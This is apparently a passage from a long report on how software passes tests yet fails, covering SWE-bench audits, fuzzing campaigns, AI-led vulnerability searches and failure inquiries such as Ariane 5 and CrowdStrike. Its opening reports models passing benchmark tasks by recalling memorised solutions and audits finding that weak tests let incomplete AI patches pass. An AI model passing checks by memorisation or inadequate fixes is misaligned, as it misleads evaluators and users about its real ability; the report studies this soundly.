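These flaws can also let a model pass by recalling the original solution, even when the same tests would reject a correct fix from someone who had not seen it. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined had seen some of them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from Django's history in its written reasoning.

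OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

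This second audit found some tests that were too strict or relied on requirements missing from the prompt, and others that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. SWE-ABS suggests that weak tests are more common than these figures indicate, since its strengthened suites lowered scores on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks by an average of 16.5 points. This may be partly because the OpenAI reviewers examined only flagged tasks, while SWE-ABS kept generating wrong fixes to see whether any would pass.

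Before these audits, the research group Epoch AI had published a more favourable estimate. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, checked 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two systems had solved raises the figure to about 10%.

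Brand and Denain's estimate of 5% to 10% covers unclear descriptions and overly strict tests. They acknowledged that a passing patch might introduce new bugs, which might make scores too high, but they did not include this in the estimate. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed" but still quotes the 5% to 10% range. OpenAI's audit alone puts the share of flawed tasks above that range.

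Unfair tests may still reject few correct patches in practice, because a patch that fails an unfair test is often wrong for other reasons too. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, to review AI patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers found a valid patch among these for only 1 of 27 issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

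### Why the percentages differ

The audits of passing programs produced very different figures:

| Programs already marked as correct | Harder check | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 877 patches from three AI tools | All the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| The same 877 patches | Developers' tests, PatchDiff and inspection | About 11% (estimate) |
| 584 patches for 26 tasks with weak tests | UTBoost's tests | 15.7% |
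| 11,041 patches from 30 agents | UTBoost's tests | 1.0% |
| The same 11,041 patches | SWE-ABS's tests | 19.8% |
| 20,375 AtCoder programs | Tests from one agent | 2.9% |
| The same 20,375 programs | Tests from five agents | 4.4% |

The choice of patches explains most of the gap between the two UTBoost figures. The 15.7% figure covers only patches for tasks that the researchers already knew had weak tests, while the 1.0% figure covers all passing patches from 30 agents, including those for tasks with good tests. The agents also differed between the two audits, and UTBoost's tests exposed a wrong patch in 26 tasks in the original audit but in only 10 in the SWE-ABS team's collection.

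Stronger tests make an even larger difference. On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected 105 and SWE-ABS's rejected 2,184, about 20 times as many. An audit that finds few errors may therefore have used weak tests.

The results also depend on how each study judges correctness. Wang and colleagues left a patch undecided when the issue did not make clear whether it was correct, whereas SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails its corrected tests as wrong. Counting the undecided patches as wrong would have raised Wang and colleagues' estimate from 11% to about 31%, well above the SWE-ABS figure. The contest rules leave much less room for such disagreement, which may be one reason the AtCoder figures are low. Those programs also came from human contestants working on short, self-contained problems.

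METR applied a broader standard by asking maintainers whether they would accept each patch into their project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, without knowing who or what had written them. They also approved only 68% of 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI patches. Some of the rejected patches failed to resolve the issue or broke other code, but others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Human contributors normally revise their work after a review, but the agents had no chance to do so.

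## Intensive testing of software that had passed its own suite

The audits of SWE-bench and AtCoder covered single patches and short programs. Testers have also run long campaigns against whole products that people already relied on, such as compilers and databases. Most of these campaigns use fuzzing, which generates far more inputs than anyone could write by hand. Nobody can work out the correct output for every input, so a fuzzer needs another way to detect failures.

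### How a fuzzer searches

The simplest fuzzers send random characters to a program and wait for it to crash. Since about 2014, most have also used feedback from the program, an approach that the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made practical. AFL repeats a short loop:

1. Take an input from a collection, which at first holds a few sample files.
2. Alter it at random, for example by changing, deleting or copying some of its bytes.
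3. Run the program on the result. Markers that AFL has added to the program record which paths it takes.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input for the developers.
5. If the program took a new path or repeated a loop a different number of times, add the input to the collection. Otherwise discard it.

The fifth step makes a large difference. Consider a program that fails only on inputs that begin with the word FUZZ:

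```
if data[0] == 'F':
    if data[1] == 'U':
        if data[2] == 'Z':
            if data[3] == 'Z':
                crash()
```

Four random bytes spell the word about once in 4.3 billion attempts. A fuzzer with feedback keeps the first input that starts with F, because that input takes a new path through the program, and then works on the second letter. If it changes one of the four bytes at random each time, it needs about 1,024 attempts per letter, or roughly 4,100 in total. But if the program compared all four letters in a single step, a partly correct input would take the same path as a wrong one, and the fuzzer would have to guess the whole word at once.

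Fuzzing can build on a standard suite. The slides *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies* recommend ordinary tests as starting points for the collection.

### Recognising a failure without an expected answer

A crash is the easiest failure to detect. If the averaging function runs in a language where division by zero stops the program, a fuzzer that tries a count of 0 will find the fault. Developers can expose more faults this way by adding assertions to the program itself, which stop it when a condition that should always be true is false. Tools such as AddressSanitizer do the same for many memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

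Another method, called differential testing, compares two programs that should give the same output. Suppose a second programmer has also written an averaging function. Given a total of 10 and a count of 0, the original returns infinity and the new one reports an error. The difference shows that something is wrong, though a person still has to decide which version is right. If both programmers forgot about zero, the two functions would give the same output and the fault would stay hidden.

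A tester with only one program can use metamorphic testing, which checks relations between the program's own outputs. For example, doubling both the total and the count should leave the average unchanged. A faulty function that always divides by 2 fails this check, because it returns 5 for a total of 10 and a count of 2, but 10 for a total of 20 and a count of 4. A function that always returns 5 passes, but a second relation can catch it, for example that doubling only the total should double the average. Neither relation reveals the missing check for zero, because the function returns infinity when the count is zero, and infinity satisfies both.

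### Random characters against Unix utilities

Fuzzing got its name from a project at the University of Wisconsin. One researcher was working from home over a phone line during a storm, and was surprised when noise on the line added stray characters to his commands and crashed ordinary programs. In Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, the team reproduced this deliberately by sending streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 standard programs on several versions of the Unix operating system. They counted a failure only if a program crashed or hung.

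Miller and colleagues found that between 24% and 33% of the programs failed on each system they tested fully. The two most popular text editors were among the programs that failed. IBM's version of Unix, AIX, had gone through commercial product testing, yet 12 of the 49 programs tested on it failed. They concluded that random input exposes errors that traditional testing does not easily find.

In one failure, two working parts combined badly. The input `!o%8f` asks a command-line program called csh to repeat the last command that began with "o%8f". When csh found no such command, it put those characters into an error message, which it passed to a printing routine. The routine treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number, but there was no number to print, and on one system csh crashed. A developer testing the error message with an ordinary word would have seen nothing wrong.

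Thirty years later, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, used the same basic method on current systems:

| Study | System | Programs tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | HP's Unix machine (highest rate) | 75 | 25 (33%) |
| 1989 | AIX (lowest rate) | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| 2021 | FreeBSD | 78 | 15 (19%) |
| 2021 | macOS | 76 | 12 (16%) |
| 2021 | Linux | 74 | 9 (12%) |

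The comparison is rough because the lists of programs differ between the studies. *Fuzz Revisited (1995)* found that many utilities still crashed, yet the 2021 failure rates were somewhat higher than those in the team's studies of 1995, 2000 and 2006. Some of the faults had been in the code for years, and regular use of the 1989 method could have caught them much earlier. These failures are a poor argument for elaborate final testing, since a well-known test that takes little effort would have been enough to find them.

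### Random programs against compilers

A compiler rejects random characters as soon as it tries to read them, so they can't test most of it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. At each point, Csmith uses a table of probabilities to choose a construct that the language allows there, such as a loop or an assignment. It then picks variables and functions to fill the construct, or creates new ones. Csmith checks whether each new piece of code is safe and discards it if it isn't.

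The safety check is the difficult part because the C standard lists 191 kinds of "undefined" behaviour, such as exceeding the largest value a signed whole number can hold, for which a compiler may produce any result. For another 52 kinds of behaviour, the compiler may choose between several results. If a test program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could disagree. Csmith avoids them, so every program it generates has one right output, though nobody knows that output in advance.

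Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If a compiler's checksum differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. The majority can be wrong, as it was once in the AtCoder audit, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

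"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Testing revealed both kinds of error in each commercial compiler within a few hours. One version of the compiler GCC, supplied with Ubuntu Linux, mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. The standard version of GCC, which lacked Ubuntu's many patches, did not have this bug.

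Yang and colleagues attribute these results to unusual combinations of ordinary language features, which fixed test suites under-represent. Measuring code coverage could not have revealed this weakness, because adding Csmith's programs to the existing suites of GCC and another compiler, LLVM, did not significantly increase the amount of compiler code that ran.

The result was different for CompCert, whose developers had proved mathematically that its central stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six bugs in its unverified front end that made it silently produce wrong code. Because of one, a compiled program treated −1 as no smaller than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, though the assembler caught the invalid instructions. The developers later extended the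 proof to more of the front end.

In the verified stages, the team found none of the optimisation bugs it had found in every other compiler. The development version of early 2011 produced no wrong code in tests that took about six years of processor time. These results support the finding of Fonseca and colleagues that errors in verified systems cluster at the limits of what the proof covers.

### SQLite

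SQLite, a small database engine built into phones and web browsers, is a demanding case because its developers test it heavily. SQLite's own account of its testing, updated in April 2026, describes about 156,000 lines of code and 590 times as much test code. The suites exercise every branch of the core and satisfy MC/DC, the strict coverage measure used in aviation, though this coverage excludes extensions such as text search. Before a release, one of the test systems runs about 248 million tests, and developers go through a checklist of about 200 items by hand.

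Many of the tests simulate failures. Some simulate running out of memory by making the first memory request fail, then the second, and so on until the operation finishes without a failure. Others simulate a power cut in the middle of a write, then check that the database is intact. The developers also use mutation testing to find branches that the suite runs but does not check.

When AFL appeared in 2014, fuzzers began to find many problems in SQLite. Most were assertions that failed in obscure circumstances, but there were also crashes and a few wrong answers. The developers don't say how many problems were found in total.

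One explanation from SQLite's developers is that a 100% coverage target discourages defensive code, which handles situations that should never occur. If the programmer is right that a situation can't occur, no test can reach the code for it, so the team has a reason to leave that code out. A fuzzer may then find an input that produces a situation the program has no code to handle. The developers try to avoid this by marking defensive conditions so that the coverage tool ignores them. They still consider MC/DC good for reliability in normal use, and fuzzing good for resistance to attack. Full coverage also helps them fix the bugs fuzzers find without breaking something else.

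Earlier fuzzers altered either the SQL commands or the database file. In late 2018 the developers introduced dbsqlfuzz, which alters both together, and it found obscure faults that the others had missed. It runs continuously on about 16 processor cores and tries roughly 500 million cases a day, though another passage of the same document gives the figure as one billion.

None of these fuzzers was well suited to detecting wrong answers. Manuel Rigger, a researcher whom the developers single out, found many cases where SQLite returned one without crashing. His tool SQLancer generates databases and queries, then checks relations between the results. One relation uses the fact that a condition in SQL can be true, false or unknown. Take a table of three people aged 25, 40 and unknown:

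| Query | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Age is over 30 | the 40-year-old |
| Age is not over 30 | the 25-year-old |
| Whether age is over 30 is unknown | the person with no recorded age |

Together, the three results must contain every person exactly once. If a faulty shortcut in the engine omits the 40-year-old from the first result, only two people remain and the tool reports a bug.

SQLite's developers already had strong checks for wrong answers. They ran 7.2 million queries on SQLite and four other database engines and compared the results. They also reran test suites with SQLite's optimizations switched off, which should make queries slower without changing the answers. But these checks used a fixed set of queries, while the fuzzers tried new queries and mostly looked for crashes and failed assertions. SQLancer both tried new queries and checked the answers, which probably explains much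 of its success.

Little of this testing is done just before release. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests changes to SQLite as they come in, and now finds faults only in recent code. Fuzzing began as an outside search for unknown faults, but SQLite's developers now also keep a few thousand of the most informative fuzzer inputs and rerun them in the ordinary test suite.

### Bug searches led by AI models

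AI models have been finding faults in heavily fuzzed software since at least 2024, when Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in SQLite. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for security flaws using a model that it initially released only to selected organisations. Each copy of the model receives a program's source code and a request to find a security flaw. It reads the code for possible flaws, then runs the program to check whether they are real. So that the copies don't keep finding the same flaw, the researchers assign each one a different file, starting with those the model rates most likely to contain bugs.

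The best-known result is a fault in FFmpeg, a library that many video services and browsers use to decode video. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), FFmpeg thanked the company for sending working patches, which is evidence that the fault existed but not that the number is correct. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted the runs, and nobody appears to have published an independent check.

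The fault makes the claim plausible. A video frame consists of small blocks, grouped into "slices". FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to, and initially fills it with 65,535, which means "no slice yet". The entries cannot hold anything larger, but FFmpeg set no limit on the number of slices. If a frame has 65,536 of them, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535, the same as the marker for "no slice yet". The decoder then treats a position outside the frame as a neighbouring block and writes to memory it should not touch.

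Real frames contain only a handful of slices, so a test can reach the line any number of times without putting the program into a wrong state, just as the averaging function works for every count except 0. Feedback gives a fuzzer little help here because AFL and similar tools sort the number of times a piece of code repeats into broad ranges. The highest range is 128 or more, so these tools may treat a frame with 60,000 slices the same as one with 200. Someone reading the code can notice that the counter may outgrow the table.

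Five million executions may also be less testing than it sounds. A high-definition frame contains 8,160 blocks, so if the line runs once per block, about 25 seconds of ordinary video would run it five million times. The stronger evidence is that the flaw had been there since 2010 in a library that researchers fuzz intensively, and Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it.

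The search needed many attempts. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other flaws. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that an attacker could use to crash a machine remotely. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

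The yield varies between projects. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), a report by the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, describes how the model's five findings were reduced to one vulnerability. Curl has 176,000 lines of code, and its developers have written each line more than four times on average. A raw list of AI findings can overstate the number of vulnerabilities, so maintainers' reports are better evidence than totals announced by a model's developer.

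Anthropic announced thousands of serious vulnerabilities in April 2026, but fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found were fully patched at the time, so outsiders could examine very few. Professional reviewers checked 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. In a later update, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks, a partner in the project, contained over five times as many patches as usual. This suggests the searches led to real repairs, although the number of patches does not measure how serious the faults were.

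### How much harm the faults would have done

All these campaigns found faults in software that had passed its own tests. They do not measure how often users would have encountered those faults, because the testers did not draw their inputs from normal use. A compiler bug that Csmith triggers once in a thousand programs might affect one programmer in a million, or none.

The GCC team gave 25 of the 79 bugs that Csmith found in its compiler the highest priority, which blocks a release. Of the bugs found in these campaigns, these come closest to this report's definition of critical failures, though the priority reflects the developers' judgement and not any harm to users. By contrast, most of the bugs Rigger found involved obscure conversions between data types, and many were in features that SQLite had not yet released. Many of the false assertions that AFL found would not have stopped the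 program for users, because the released version of SQLite omits assertions to run faster, though the underlying mistakes might still have caused trouble.

An attacker chooses a program's input, so they can deliberately trigger a failure that would never happen by accident. Frequency in normal use is therefore the wrong way to measure the risk of a security flaw. Security flaws still vary in severity, and Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and believe it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

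### Why a repeated method finds less and less

A campaign usually finds the common faults first. Suppose a fuzzer tries a million inputs a day on each machine, and a program has four faults, each ten times rarer than the last:

| Fault | Inputs that trigger it | Average time to find it with one machine | Machines needed to find it in one day on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1 million | 1 day | 1 |
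| B | 1 in 10 million | 10 days | 10 |
| C | 1 in 100 million | 100 days | 100 |
| D | 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 days | 1,000 |

Ten machines find fault A in about two and a half hours instead of a day. But the testers need ten times as many machines to find one more fault in the same day, and ten times as many again to find the next.

Böhme and Falk reported this pattern in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), using campaigns on nearly 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, testers could find the known bugs in about half the time. But for each additional new bug they wanted to find in a fixed time, they had to multiply the number of machines, perhaps by two. The multiplier depends on how quickly the remaining faults become rarer, so the factor of ten in the table is only illustrative.

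Fixing the faults that a test method finds also improves the product's later results with that method. In an experiment with a million Csmith programs, the share that crashed LLVM fell from 4.6% in version 1.9 to 0.002% in version 2.8, while LLVM's developers were fixing bugs that Csmith had found. The improvement is real, but only for the kinds of program that Csmith generates. Those programs never used floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion (functions that call themselves), so even a crash rate of zero would have revealed little about faults in those features. The same limit applies to Csmith's clean result for CompCert.

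Testers can often find more faults by changing the method than by adding machines. A fuzzer that never alters the database file cannot find a fault that requires a damaged file, however long it runs. After SQLite's developers adopted dbsqlfuzz, bug reports from external fuzzers almost stopped. A method with a different oracle could still find wrong answers that those fuzzers were not built to detect.

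To decide when to stop, testers can estimate the chance that the next input will reveal new behaviour. They can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during their wartime codebreaking. The tester counts the behaviours that have appeared exactly once, such as paths through the program that only one input has taken, and divides that count by the number of inputs so far. If a million random inputs have produced 50 such paths, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 1 in 20,000.

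The reason is a short calculation. Let p be the chance that an input shows a particular behaviour. After n inputs, that behaviour is still unseen with probability (1 − p)^n. Adding up over all behaviours gives:

```
chance that the next input shows something new = sum of p × (1 − p)^n
expected number seen exactly once, divided by n = sum of p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)
```

For large n the two sums are almost equal, so the tester can estimate the first from the second, which is observable. Behaviours that have appeared only once are a sign that others about as rare have not appeared yet.

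This Good–Turing estimate assumes that every input comes from the same random source. A fuzzer with feedback breaks that assumption because it changes its inputs based on earlier results, so the estimate may be too high or too low. The estimate also counts new behaviours, most of which are not faults.

The estimate also doesn't show how many behaviours remain unseen. A 1 in 20,000 chance of something new could come from a single unseen path that one input in 20,000 would take, or from 2,000 paths that one input in 40 million would take each. The single path is easy to find with a little more testing, but a fuzzer would need a long time to find all 2,000. In 1989, Miller and colleagues admitted that they could not estimate how many bugs remained in any program they had tested. Testers can now use better statistics to recognise when a particular search is finding little that is new, but not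 to predict what a different search would find.

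## Four failures and the tests that came before them

A testing campaign finds faults but doesn't show how much harm they would have done. After a failure, investigators start from the harm and work back to the fault and the tests that missed it. An independent board investigated the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, and a joint NASA and Boeing team investigated the first flight of the Starliner spacecraft. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare wrote their own accounts of their outages, and outsiders have less chance to check those accounts.

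### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about half a minute after lift-off on its first flight. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), an inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the guidance software.

The rocket carried two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve. Each calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one with a maximum of 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value grew too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. Both units ran the same software, so both shut down, the reserve unit a fraction of a second before the active one. As it failed, the active unit sent out diagnostic information, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that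 had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The calculation aligned the guidance unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers let it run for about 40 seconds of flight so that a late pause in the countdown would not force them to repeat the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the project kept it so the two rockets would have the same software. But Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.

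Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit processor load, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data.

The guidance unit passed rigorous environmental tests, some under conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was likely to produce. The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight, including the planned trajectory, with much of the real equipment connected, but software models replaced the guidance units. The real unit was included only in separate checks of its electrical connections and communications.

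A test bench can't reproduce the acceleration of a launch, but engineers could have fed the unit artificial acceleration signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault if the signals had followed Ariane 5's trajectory. Simulations after the accident support that conclusion, since the guidance software failed in the same way when engineers gave it the actual flight's trajectory.

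Two decisions explain why nobody ran the test. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against it. The project also originally planned to use the real units in the full-flight simulations, but dropped that plan in 1992. Its engineers considered the units fully qualified already. They also doubted that the test electronics could produce precise enough signals, and needed a model to simulate some failures. The board called these arguments "technically valid" but thought the project should have accepted less precision to test the whole system.

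The supplier's tests of the unit did not include the trajectory. The full-flight simulations used a software model in place of the real unit, because the engineers who ran them relied on the supplier's tests to cover it.

### Starliner

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. On its uncrewed first flight in December 2019, it missed the engine firing that should have put it into a stable orbit. The capsule was supposed to copy the time from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. According to *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), reprinted by Orbiter.ch Space News, it copied the time nearly 11 hours before launch. After separation, the software therefore calculated that the time for the firing had long passed. Controllers commanded the firing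 manually, but the capsule had used too much fuel to reach the station and landed two days later.

Boeing and the rocket's operator, United Launch Alliance, had simulated the launch together, but they ended each run when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the engine firing due about half an hour after lift-off. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* quotes John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, as saying that running the simulation "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error.

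A single test run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. The team divided the mission into segments because it considered this more logical. Mulholland said the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock. He told reporters that the decision to divide the mission was "definitely not a matter of cost" (Space Daily, *Boeing says longer Starliner software tests could have prevented flight failure*).

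Mulholland's account implies that the clock was already wrong during the simulations. If so, the tests triggered the fault but ended before it affected the flight, and nobody checked the clock itself. Comparing the capsule's clock with the rocket's at separation would have exposed the error without a longer run.

The flight also revealed a second defect before it could do any harm. Starliner's service module, which carries its main engines, separates from the crew capsule before re-entry and then fires its thrusters to move away. The software controlling this had the wrong map of the thrusters. According to Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*, the error could have driven the module back into the capsule, and a member of NASA's safety panel said it had "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure".

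Boeing had tested this software with an emulator, a stand-in for the propulsion controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for engine tests. The emulator also lacked the correct map, so the software passed. After the clock error, engineers reviewed other parts of the code. The real controller was back in the laboratory by then, and they repeated the sequence with it, found the fault and sent the capsule a correction before it returned to Earth.

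The same sequence passed with the emulator and failed with the controller, which is unusually direct evidence for the value of testing with real parts. But one timing error had already spoiled the mission, which gave the engineers a reason to look again that they had lacked before launch.

SlashGear's *NASA Found Critical Boeing Starliner Bugs* quotes NASA as saying that testers missed the defects "despite their detectability". Mulholland accepted there were gaps but denied that the team had taken shortcuts. The investigators eventually made 80 recommendations. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), 21 of these concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. NASA also promised to increase its oversight of Boeing's software and to audit the scripts used in testing.

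### CrowdStrike

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, an update made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a missing value. Falcon regularly receives files of detection rules, and each rule fills in a form with a fixed number of fields. In February 2024 the company introduced a form with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first, every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. On 19 July, one of two new rules had a specific criterion there.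 Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the 20-value list in memory and crashed Windows.

The faulty form had passed several kinds of test:

- *Functional tests.* The automated ones used 12 fixed cases, which CrowdStrike had chosen to represent normal use. Someone had filled in the form by hand with a wildcard in field 21 every time.
- *A stress test.* It checked how the form affected the system under load, using a rule that matched any possible value.
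- *Use by customers.* According to a CrowdStrike summary that the consultancy Kepner-Tregoe reprinted, the company released the first rules on 5 March and three more updates in April, all without trouble.
- *Validation of the new file.* A program checked the July rules before release, but it assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike tested each new version of Falcon intensively, including fuzzing and stress tests with deliberate faults, before submitting it to Microsoft for certification. But those tests used the rule files that existed at the time. CrowdStrike could later change Falcon's behavior by sending a new rule file, which did not go through the same process.

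A much smaller test would have exposed the fault. Testing one rule for each field, with a specific criterion in that field, would have taken 21 tests, and the last would have crashed the test machine. Loading the July file on a single affected computer would also have exposed it, because Falcon crashed as soon as Windows reported the kind of event the new rules covered. Finding this failure would have taken almost no repetition, unlike finding one that occurs once in 100,000 uses.

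CrowdStrike doesn't explain why nobody tried a specific criterion in field 21. It says nobody loaded the new file before release because it tested an initial rule for each form and relied on the validator for later ones. The company also sent these updates to customers without staging the release. A staged release would have limited the damage even if every test had passed. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases, tests of every new rule, and tests with a specific criterion in each field.

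The functional tests never used the specific criterion as an input. The validator did examine the faulty rule, but its check relied on the wrong assumption that Falcon's code supplied 21 values. It took that number from the form's definition, which was correct, without checking it against the code.

### Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites. On 18 November 2025, much of the traffic through it failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) calls this its worst outage since 2019.

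One of Cloudflare's services estimates whether a person or a bot sent each request. Its model reads a file listing the features, or request traits, that it uses to identify bots. A database query regenerates this file every few minutes, and Cloudflare sends each new version to its whole network.

That morning, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the details of some tables they already had access to. The query asked for the columns of a table by name but didn't specify which database the table was in. After the change, it also returned matching columns from a second database. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates took it above 200, the most that the software handling web traffic could accept. That software checked the limit, but it had no way to handle the resulting error and stopped. (Cloudflare describes the rows as "more than doubling",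 although a list of about 60 would have to more than triple to exceed 200.)

Cloudflare's account does not mention any test that passed before the change, so this case is weaker evidence about test suites than the others. Giving the traffic software a file with 201 features would have revealed the crash. Running the query on an updated part of the database and comparing the result with the previous file would have revealed the duplicates. Cloudflare does not say whether anyone had considered either test. It plans to start checking files from its own systems as strictly as data from users, which suggests that it had trusted its own files more. The oversized file was probably an unreached input.

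The engineers introduced the permission change gradually, but this offered little protection because every faulty file went to the whole network at once. The gradual rollout also made the problem harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing, and the team at first suspected an attack.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which gave every request a bot score of zero without returning errors. Customers who blocked bots could therefore have turned away real visitors. A test with the oversized file would have missed this fault if it had checked only for crashes.

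In both this outage and the Ariane accident, the software detected the problem, and its response caused the damage. Testing only valid values could not have revealed this. Testers would have had to supply a value beyond the limit and see what the rest of the system did.

### Checks that never ran

Tests can also fail to run without anyone noticing. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes nine cases in which a person or a program claimed more than the evidence supported. Only the first concerns a release gate, which was used for a system that searches sensor readings for particular conditions. In one run, the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although it had run neither of its two checks for false alarms and only six of its eight checks for consistency. A database was not ready, so the other checks could not produce a result.

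For the false alarms, the gate applied a rule like this:

```
failures = number of completed checks that failed
pass if failures == 0
```

If no check completes, the number of failures is zero and the gate passes. This continued for about two weeks. Jeon then made the gate fail whenever fewer checks completed than it should have run. The next run failed because the same two consistency checks were missing. Jeon recommends testing every gate with a case in which no check runs, since tests that all produce results can't reveal this fault.

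The other eight cases vary widely. In one, backup files had the expected sizes and checksums but could not be loaded. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, a counter of free memory slots reached 15,692 although the total capacity was 8,192. LiteLLM, also open-source, stored a user's setting for how long to keep data but never applied it. Another case involved only the order of four rows in a report and changed no conclusion. By Jeon's count, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed seven of the nine.

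This is one author's account of cases he selected himself. Six come from work on a private system that he has anonymised, and one is his own mistake in the paper's repository. He found the two public cases while looking for examples of this pattern, and he didn't record how many projects he examined without finding one. He also already knew what each fault was when he chose the check that would have exposed it. The cases therefore show that such errors happen, but not how often. But the logic of the gate is easy to verify independently, since any rule that only counts failures will pass an empty run.

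Knowing about the problem did not prevent it either. Jeon lists eleven times he made the same kind of error while preparing the paper. One was in a program he wrote to scan files for confidential terms, which reported that it had found none when it skipped every file.

### How the cases compare

Starliner has two rows in the table because its two defects passed in different ways.

| Case | What passed | Test that would have shown the fault | Why nobody ran it | How the defect passed |
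|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Environmental tests; flight simulations with a model of the guidance unit | Real unit with Ariane 5's trajectory | Trajectory not in the specification; unit considered already qualified | Unreached input; mismatch between test and use |
| Starliner's clock | Joint simulation up to separation | A longer run, or a check of the clock | Team did not recognise the clock's importance | Unchecked result |
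| Starliner's thruster map | Test with an emulator | Same test with the real controller | Controller in use elsewhere | Mismatch between test and use |
| CrowdStrike | 12 fixed cases; stress test; validator | Specific criterion in field 21, or new file on one machine | First not explained; company relied on the validator for new files | Unreached input; unchecked result |
| Cloudflare | Not stated | File with more than 200 features | Not stated; company probably trusted its own file | Probably unreached input |
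| Jeon's release gate | The gate itself | Comparing checks run with checks expected | Nobody saw the need | Test never run |

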